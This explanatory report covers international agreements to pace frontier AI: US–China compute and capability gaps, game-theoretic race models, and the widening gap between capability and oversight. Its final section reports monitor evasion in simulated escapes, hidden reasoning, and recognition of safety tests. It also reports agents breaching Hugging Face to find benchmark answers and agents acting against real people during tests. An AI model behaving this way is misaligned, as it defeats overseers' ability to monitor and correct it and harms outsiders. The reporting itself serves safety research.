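# International agreements to slow or limit frontier AI: how companies and states could coordinate, and how competitors could step back from a race

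## The parties, the forms an agreement can take, and the state of the competition

An international agreement to slow or limit frontier AI would commit companies, states, or both to controlling how fast the most capable AI systems improve, or to not building some of them. The idea became widely known in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in giant AI experiments, but most of the industry ignored it. In 2026 the heads of several leading companies began asking for a slower pace because AI systems had started to do much of the work of building their successors.

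### The companies and the governments over them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Three American companies lead: OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train very large models. The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), Zhipu AI (GLM) and the smaller MiniMax.

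Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run the models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on the sharing site Hugging Face. This matters for any agreement because nobody can recall weights once they are public. The practice may be fading. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the rivalry with China, describes Chinese laboratories as starting to keep their best models private.

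The governments of the United States and China matter far more than any others. The two countries account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models, according to Poleg, who charted a database of notable models. The US administration has publicly championed deregulation, but in the summer of 2026 it twice intervened to restrict or delay access to new models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. In China, the companies answer to the Communist Party, and the state has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have less influence but still matter, because their companies make chips or chipmaking machines that neither the United States nor China can easily replace.

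Data centre owners are also parties in a sense, because a limit on computing power would bind them as well as the AI developers that rent from them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its from Google and Amazon.

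### Training compute and chips

To train a model, developers run huge quantities of text and other data through it and adjust its parameters (the same numbers as the weights) a little at a time. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. For language models there is a standard approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Training a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

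More training compute has generally meant a better model. Developers also need computing power to run experiments and serve customers, so a company short of chips falls behind in research and service as well as in model quality. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls many Chinese developers "compute-poor". In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

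Governments can control chips more easily than the other ingredients of AI, such as algorithms, which an engineer can memorise and take abroad. A large training run needs many thousands of specialised processors, which are heavy, expensive and countable, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia, an American company, controls more than 80% of the market. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced chips, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML that Chinese chipmakers cannot buy. Three successive US administrations have used this concentration of suppliers to restrict what China can import. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has an interest in this claim because it competes with Chinese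 developers and campaigns for tighter controls, but executives at Chinese laboratories also say the chip shortage is one of their main constraints.

Estimates of the American advantage in computing power vary widely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's chart that cites Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, puts China at 15% and the United States at 75%. Epoch AI's figure counts chips by the owning company's nationality and excludes smuggled chips, while MUFG's is an estimate by country.

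Future supply depends heavily on policy. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites projections from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling. The ratio would fall to 10 with smuggling at its usual rate, and to about 2 if Washington allowed sales of a high-end chip then under discussion.

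### How far ahead the United States is

A lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. Because nobody can observe this directly, analysts estimate it by working out how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability.

The newest such estimate is about three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a score that an earlier Claude had reached 93 days before. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release, so estimates of the lead differ partly because people measure it at different times.

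Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI, using its own index, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026) gave a figure of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and blamed export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

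The gap in test scores between US and Chinese models seemed to be vanishing for much of 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the state newspaper China Daily put it at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). At the end of that month, the testing company Artificial Analysis made its main index harder by adding real software engineering and scientific research tasks and more private test questions. Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 65 on it, OpenAI's and Google's best models score 62, and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47, more than a quarter below the leader. The Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, notes that a Kimi model that ranked fourth in the world under the old version dropped sharply under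 the new one. 祁 still thinks the change was reasonable, because long autonomous work now matters more than answering questions.

Percentages like these are a poor guide for anyone negotiating an agreement, because the gap between two models' scores is smaller on an easy test than on a hard one, even though the time between the models is the same. The estimates in months are also rough, but they agree more closely, with nearly all the recent ones falling between three and nine months. They cover only public models, and developers on either side may have better unreleased ones.

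American companies are much closer to one another than to their Chinese rivals. Three points separate first place from second, so a US developer that slowed down alone would probably lose its position to another US developer well before a Chinese one caught up.

The Chinese lag is also surprisingly short. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years, and almost every measured lag is shorter than that. 祁 credits better algorithms and more efficient training. Anthropic points to smuggled chips, other gaps in the export controls, and distillation. The cause matters a good deal for pacing, which means deliberately controlling how fast frontier capability advances, without necessarily stopping it. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the useful question is how large the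 gap would be if the United States slowed down. If American models stopped improving, the progress Chinese developers draw from them would at least partly stop, while progress from their own chips, data and talent would continue. Published estimates of the lag don't separate these two sources of progress.

### AI systems that do AI research

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to improve AI by writing code, choosing experiments and interpreting results. When the systems need no human contribution, the process is called full recursive self-improvement. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

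This could lengthen leads. The company with the best model has the best research assistant, and the company with the most chips can run the most copies of its model and test the most ideas. Anthropic argues that an advantage in computing power produces better algorithms in this way, and that the gains compound into a durable lead. 祁 suspects this is already happening and helps explain why the Americans pulled away again in late 2026.

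A lead of the same number of months matters more when progress is faster. If progress at the frontier triples in speed, a follower that stays six months behind is behind by as much progress as used to take a year and a half.

Automation could also shorten leads. Followers can speed up their own research with any of the leaders' models they can access. Astral Codex Ten observes that most advances by one country soon reach the other, by diffusion or theft. A spy who stole the weights of a model that can do AI research would gain something like a research staff, although the thief would still need chips to run it. If a leader paused its own automated research while a follower's continued, a lead of several months might last only weeks. Whether automation lengthens or shortens leads overall depends on how much progress comes from ideas, which leak, and how much from experiments, which need chips.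 The evidence so far is a few months of test scores, which fit a growing lead about as well as an ordinary gap between releases.

### Levels of coordination and degrees of restraint

Companies can coordinate with each other or with their government, and governments can coordinate with each other. Amodei's essay sets out a plan that follows roughly this order. First, each company gives outside evaluators access to its work similar to what an employee has, which Anthropic promised to do without waiting for others. Then companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law would otherwise prevent an agreement. Finally, the democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

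Agreements also differ in how much the parties give up. The parties might only share information, or they might adopt common safeguards, such as tests and audits, while still building as fast as they like. They might also pace development, accept a pause (a temporary halt to a defined kind of AI development), or accept an outright prohibition. In principle, any of these can occur at any level.

| Degree of restraint | What the parties do | Example | Level |
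|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | Warn each other of incidents and risks | US–China hotline for AI incidents, 2026 | Government with government |
| Common safeguards | Meet the same standards at whatever speed they choose | White House accord, September 2026 | Company with government |
| Pacing | Control how fast frontier capability advances | Support for a slower pace from the four biggest laboratories, September 2026 | Company with company |
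| Pause or prohibition | Stop a defined kind of development, for a time or for good | Treaty sought by the campaign group Pause AI | Government with government |

The examples differ in how firm they are. The White House accord is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that six companies signed it and that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) adds that Washington was considering whether to give it legal force. The four laboratories announced their shared position within nine hours on a Saturday, which Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, described as a break with years of feuding, but the position does not bind them as a contract would. The treaty is only a proposal.

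Supporters of pacing often reject a pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) supports the hotline but calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first and that AI will bring great benefits. Pause AI responds to the worry about China by calling for an international pause under a treaty that China also signs, with enough enforcement to make it hold.

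Both camps therefore face the same problem. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were both open to slowing down somewhat if Chinese companies agreed to it, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei had called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct". *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement by over a thousand employees of frontier companies, describes the same pressure on both companies and countries. China has its own debate over whether it can put safety first without losing to America. Each party says, more or less openly, that it would slow down if the others did, but none yet has a reliable way to know that they would.

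## Why competitors race, and when restraint pays

In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term "prisoner's dilemma" to the trap that AI companies describe. The term comes from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Whether it fits matters because in a true prisoner's dilemma, each side would break a promise to slow down even if it were sure the other would keep it, whereas in a closely related game, each side would keep the promise once it trusted the other.

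### A worked example

Suppose two rivals each choose whether to race or hold back, with invented payoffs to illustrate their incentives. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1, because both suffer the downsides of racing and neither pulls ahead. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets −3.

If the other side holds back, a side gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back too. If the other side races, it gets 1 by racing and −3 by holding back. Racing is better either way, so in this prisoner's dilemma both sides race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back.

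So far the example leaves out the danger of racing. Suppose each side that races adds an expected loss of x to both sides, such as the chance of an uncontrollable AI system multiplied by the harm it would do. If both race, each side's expected loss from this danger is 2x.

| Outcome for one side | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 3 | x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
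| It restrains alone | −3 | −4 | −6 | −8 |
| Both race | 1 | −1 | −5 | −9 |

If the rival restrains itself, racing yields 5 − x and restraint yields 3, so racing is better only if x is below 2. If the rival races, racing yields 1 − 2x and restraint yields −3 − x, so racing is better only if x is below 4. The dilemma therefore remains when x is below 2, because racing is then better whatever the rival does. When x is above 4, restraint is better whatever the rival does. When x is between 2 and 4, each side does best by matching the other. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers joint restraint but will restrain itself only if it expects the other to do so. Some writers call it a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

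In the assurance game, each side has to estimate the chance p that its rival will restrain. Restraint pays on average if

p ≥ (4 − x) / 2

When x is 2.5, a side needs to be at least 75% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. When x is 3.5, 25% is enough. So more danger turns the dilemma into an assurance game and also reduces how much trust each side needs to hold back.

The outcome depends on how much danger each side believes there is. Suppose a cautious company thinks x is 3 and its rival thinks x is 1. The rival will race whatever the cautious company does. If the cautious company knows this, it will race too, because −5 is better than −6.

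### Playing the game repeatedly

Rivals usually face this choice many times, which gives them a way to punish cheating. Go back to the original payoffs, with no added danger. Suppose both sides restrain until one catches the other racing, and then both race for good. Until its rival finds out, a cheat gets 5 per period instead of 3. After that it gets 1 per period instead of 3. If k is the number of periods before detection and δ is the weight a side gives to the next period relative to the present one, restraint holds if

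δ^k ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

δ must be at least 0.5 if detection takes one period, 0.79 if it takes three, and 0.94 if it takes twelve. Slow detection can therefore ruin an agreement even between fairly patient parties.

A little danger also makes restraint easier to sustain here. When x is 1, a single round is still a prisoner's dilemma, but cheating brings a smaller gain and the race that follows does more harm, so the required δ falls to 0.2 for one period and 0.58 for three.

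The weight on the future, δ, also depends on how likely the race is to continue. If there is a 30% chance in each period that someone wins outright, δ cannot be higher than 0.7, and an agreement fails if cheating takes three periods to detect, however patient the parties are. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, think that repeated play generally makes cooperation easier, but that very rapid AI progress could make development more like a game that companies play only once.

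### Several teams that can each cut corners

Real developers can choose options between racing and restraint, such as testing slightly less to race slightly harder. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice with n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

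A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain, ε × s × e/μ, equals the loss, ε/n. This gives

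s = μ / (e × n)

or full safety if μ is at least e × n.

If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability c chooses s = c / (en − e + 1), capped at 1, so the weakest teams take the biggest risks. If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, also capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. When μ is 2, capability can add up to twice as much to a team's score as dropping all precautions would, and the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

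| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

More teams and more hostility between them usually make a race more dangerous. But when teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners on safety, extra teams make the race safer. Only weak teams cut corners then, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

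More surprisingly, knowing about capabilities also adds danger, because a team that sees a rival close behind can tell whether cutting corners would win it the race, while a team that knows nothing can't. But when enmity and μ are both low, it is safer for every team to know all the capabilities than for each to know only its own.

AI in late 2026 is closest to the case in which everyone knows everyone's capabilities, because outsiders test and rank each public model within days. In that case, a leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead without being overtaken. Since the leading American companies are closest to one another in capability, the pressure to skip precautions should be strongest among them, unless they mind losing to each other much less than losing to China.

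The parties to an agreement need to know whether their rivals are keeping their promises, which is different from knowing how capable they are. The teams in this model can't make agreements, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to take. The model therefore doesn't show that rivals who want an agreement should tell each other nothing.

### Uncertainty about who will win

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. Two states compete, and each has a performance k, equal to its capability minus its safety. The chance that state 1 wins is

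exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

where m is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably better performance leads to victory. With a performance lead of 0.1, a state wins 62% of the time if m is 5 and 99% of the time if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because the same small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. When a race is not very decisive, states are safer if they know each other's capabilities, because a state that learns it is far behind stops taking risks to catch up. When a race is very decisive and the states are hostile, this knowledge makes the race more dangerous, because states that learn they are close cut their precautions sharply. In the main example, with enmity of 0.9, knowing each other's capabilities becomes more dangerous once decisiveness (m) reaches about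 6.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted, without proof, that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible information might have prevented that race. By contrast, the launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 led the Americans to speed up, because it showed them that they were close behind. These cases make both mechanisms plausible, but they don't test the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit it.

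Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. Once the Americans became confident that a bomb would work, they stopped publishing and spent heavily. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is probably high when competitors expect fast progress, as the leading AI companies now do. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues used excitement about language models as an example of hype that could make a race needlessly dangerous. That example now looks mistaken, but a race is no safer when the hype is justified.

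A race is also more dangerous when safety depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's, because each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This probably applies to AI, since a company in second place could also lose control of a powerful system.

### What makes developers more likely to cooperate

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked what would persuade companies to keep investing in safety while they compete. Their answer starts from a general version of the worked example. Let a be the payoff when both cooperate, b the payoff for cooperating alone, c the payoff for defecting alone and d the payoff when both defect. A company that thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p should cooperate if

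p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other more (higher p), when they gain more from joint cooperation (higher a), when they lose less by cooperating alone (higher b), when they gain less by cheating (lower c), and when a race would be worse for everyone (lower d).

A small change in payoffs can greatly reduce how sure each side needs to be that its rival will restrain. In the worked example with x = 3, the required probability is 50%. If some arrangement raised the payoff for restraining alone from −6 to −5.5, the required probability would fall to one-third.

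Trust and incentives also affect each other. A company that shows it trusts a rival gives the rival a reason to trust it, and distrust spreads in the same way. This makes vague agreements risky, because if nobody has defined how much safety work is enough, a company may break the agreement without meaning to, or wrongly suspect a rival of breaking it.

Askell and colleagues point out that drug companies also want to get to market first, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. This is probably because regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive to sell. These pressures are weaker in AI, because customers can't easily judge a model's safety and much of the harm could fall on people who never bought it. Companies can also cooperate on safety and still compete on everything else.

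### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

Many people who want the United States to race believe that the first country to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would gain a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this belief and argue that it makes racing a mistake.

If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, they reason, that power would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The leader would lose its advantage if spies stole the technology, but keeping them out would give the rival more reason to attack. Gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in capability, which is when control would be hardest. Even a superintelligence that stayed under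 control would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country, so an American victory might not preserve American democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face an assurance game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both restrain and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and a state that restrains alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should restrain if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. They therefore think verification can be far from perfect. But the low threshold depends on the payoffs they chose. A government that valued racing alone at 12 instead of 2 would face a prisoner's dilemma.

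They also give an example in which racing is rational. A government believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that its rival will build it. Because the government considers domination by the rival as bad as extinction, it builds. To change that decision, an agreement would have to lower the chance of the rival building superintelligence to below 10%.

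### Whether the winner's advantage would last

The case for racing is strongest if victory is permanent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that being months behind could mean being behind forever, and that any arms control agreement would be unstable because breaking out of it would be too easy. The writer Hunter Ash adds that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but says of superintelligence, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action." The loser would have no chance to retaliate. Ash thinks restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is well above 50%.

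*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher that quotes both of them, replies with a simple calculation. Let q be the chance that the winner loses control of its AI, W the value of winning and D the harm of a disaster. If neither side builds, both get 0. Racing against a restrained rival pays (1 − q)W − qD, so restraint is better if

q > W / (W + D)

If disaster is as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 50%, as Ash suggests. If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold falls to 10%. Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. One commenter objected that leaders might value victory much more than these ratios assume, because superintelligence could save them from dying of old age.

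The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, so the fear of losing can't turn this assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. But the worse losing is, the surer each side must be that its rival will hold back. Suppose q is 20%, disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, and each side has an equal chance of winning a race. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side needs to be 44% sure that its rival will hold back. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be 71% sure. Aschenbrenner's worry is a good reason to demand strong checks, but it doesn't show that agreement is impossible.

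*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result in a model where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and the winner takes everything. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Under the paper's formulas, evenly matched states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible will race if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they face an assurance game, in which each does best to hold back if the other does. Above 8.9, restraint is best whatever the rival does. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

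The model also has a case in which only one side shows restraint. A leader that is far ahead pauses because it expects to win without taking risks, while the follower races because it has no other chance to catch up. The follower stops only if it fears catastrophe enough, so a confident leader may not be able to stop the race by setting an example.

The advantage of being ahead might not last. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and others who expect spies to erode any lead. Rendall and colleagues add that governments might still strike early in a crisis if they believed, even wrongly, that a rival was about to gain a permanent advantage. Askell and colleagues note that companies that enter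 a market late often do better than those that enter first, because they can copy the earlier companies and learn from their mistakes.

### How much time safety costs a leader

Another reply is that safety is too cheap to affect the race. Astral Codex Ten estimated in late 2025 that testing a model for dangerous abilities would cost about $25 million, at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion that training GPT-6 would probably cost. People at AI companies suggested 1% once staff time, complexity and delay were included, and the next round of likely rules, such as outside audits, might add another 1%. Together, these costs would shrink a tenfold American advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. If a tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of one to two years, the loss is three to six days.

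Some precautions might even lengthen a lead, because securing a data centre against an AI's escape also makes it harder for spies to enter.

If this is right, the worked example overstates the temptation to cheat, at least for modest rules. Suppose the payoff from racing alone is 3.1 instead of 5, because skipping the tests gains little. An added danger of just over 0.1 would then end the prisoner's dilemma, and in the repeated game with three-period detection, δ would need to be only 0.36. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this corresponds to a high μ, where capability matters much more than cutting corners.

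But the estimate covers testing, reporting and audits, not a pause or a rule that makes a company wait until it can show that a model is under control. Those measures delay development directly, and an advantage in computing power can't shorten a six-month wait. A six-month pause could use up most or all of the American lead of three to nine months if Chinese developers continued at full speed.

If enough of foreign developers' progress comes from American models, a slowdown in the United States might slow them too. *America First*, a 2026 essay, suggests that restraint by the United States alone might then work nearly as well as a global agreement, though its author calls this speculation. A single American company that paused would not have the same effect on its American rivals, because they do their own frontier research.

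## How the gap between capability and oversight changes the chances of agreement

In the worked example of a race, rivals who see more danger are more willing to hold back together. With frontier AI, much of the danger comes from the capability–oversight gap, the difference between what AI systems can do and how well people can evaluate, monitor and correct them. A wider gap gives competitors more reason to agree. But weak oversight makes an agreement harder to write and verify, and fast progress leaves less time to negotiate one.

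### Measuring capability

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to do most of them so that it can time them. The agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can take this form:

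P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs for a task, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length, in human time, at which the agent succeeds half the time), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works alone for two hours or can do any two-hour job. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people METR times start without background knowledge, like new employees.

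AI systems are becoming too capable for this test to measure reliably. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, a new Claude model already had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks to tell strong models apart. In May, METR warned that all its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

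METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November, but the team behind the update still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The growth rate is more certain than the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

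Pretraining loss measures only how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, before developers teach it to solve problems, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's figures in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, partly to support shared limits on capability. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

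People disagree about what this means. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), but accepts that it's possible because OpenAI used only a small amount of text. Two broader capability indices show no such break. METR suggested on 5 December that this mismatch might arise because models differ in how well they use extra output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

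Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong signs that progress had sped up in three of four capability measures by April. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic from the inside in October and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Outsiders can't check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

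### Measuring oversight

Oversight has no measure equivalent to the time horizon. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tracks one part of oversight, monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers typically have one AI system monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning text it writes as it works.

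On 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the report's technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

The Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) describes an experiment that tested how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing down any working. Earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong student about six minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would not detect any of this work.

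In another experiment, AISI told models to escape a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. It refused to try in 64% of its runs, which the 45% figure excludes. The rate for the newest model that AISI tested, whose developer it didn't name, was 32%. Monitors still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and AISI considers monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

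Monitoring would matter less if testers could establish in advance that a model was safe, but safety tests are becoming less informative too. An article in METR's *Notes* examined 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. A model that can recognise a safety test might behave well only during tests, so a good result is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

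To measure the gap, researchers would need to express capability and oversight in the same unit. Task length is a natural candidate, because they could compare the longest tasks an agent can complete with the longest harmful tasks that monitors reliably catch. AISI's 40-minute figure is a step towards this, because it expresses hidden reasoning in human working time. So far, researchers have evidence that capability is rising and monitorability is falling, but not of how far apart they are.

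### Danger as a reason to agree

In the summer of 2026, two incidents made the gap visible to people outside the field. In one, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a cybersecurity benchmark when the agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, OpenAI concluded the agents were extremely focused on solving the benchmark and had inferred that the site might hold the answers.

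The other incident happened in July at AISI. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs of a cybersecurity test, agents went beyond their task and "took sustained action against real people". Like the Hugging Face breach, this showed that agents can harm outsiders while specialists are testing them, before any public release.

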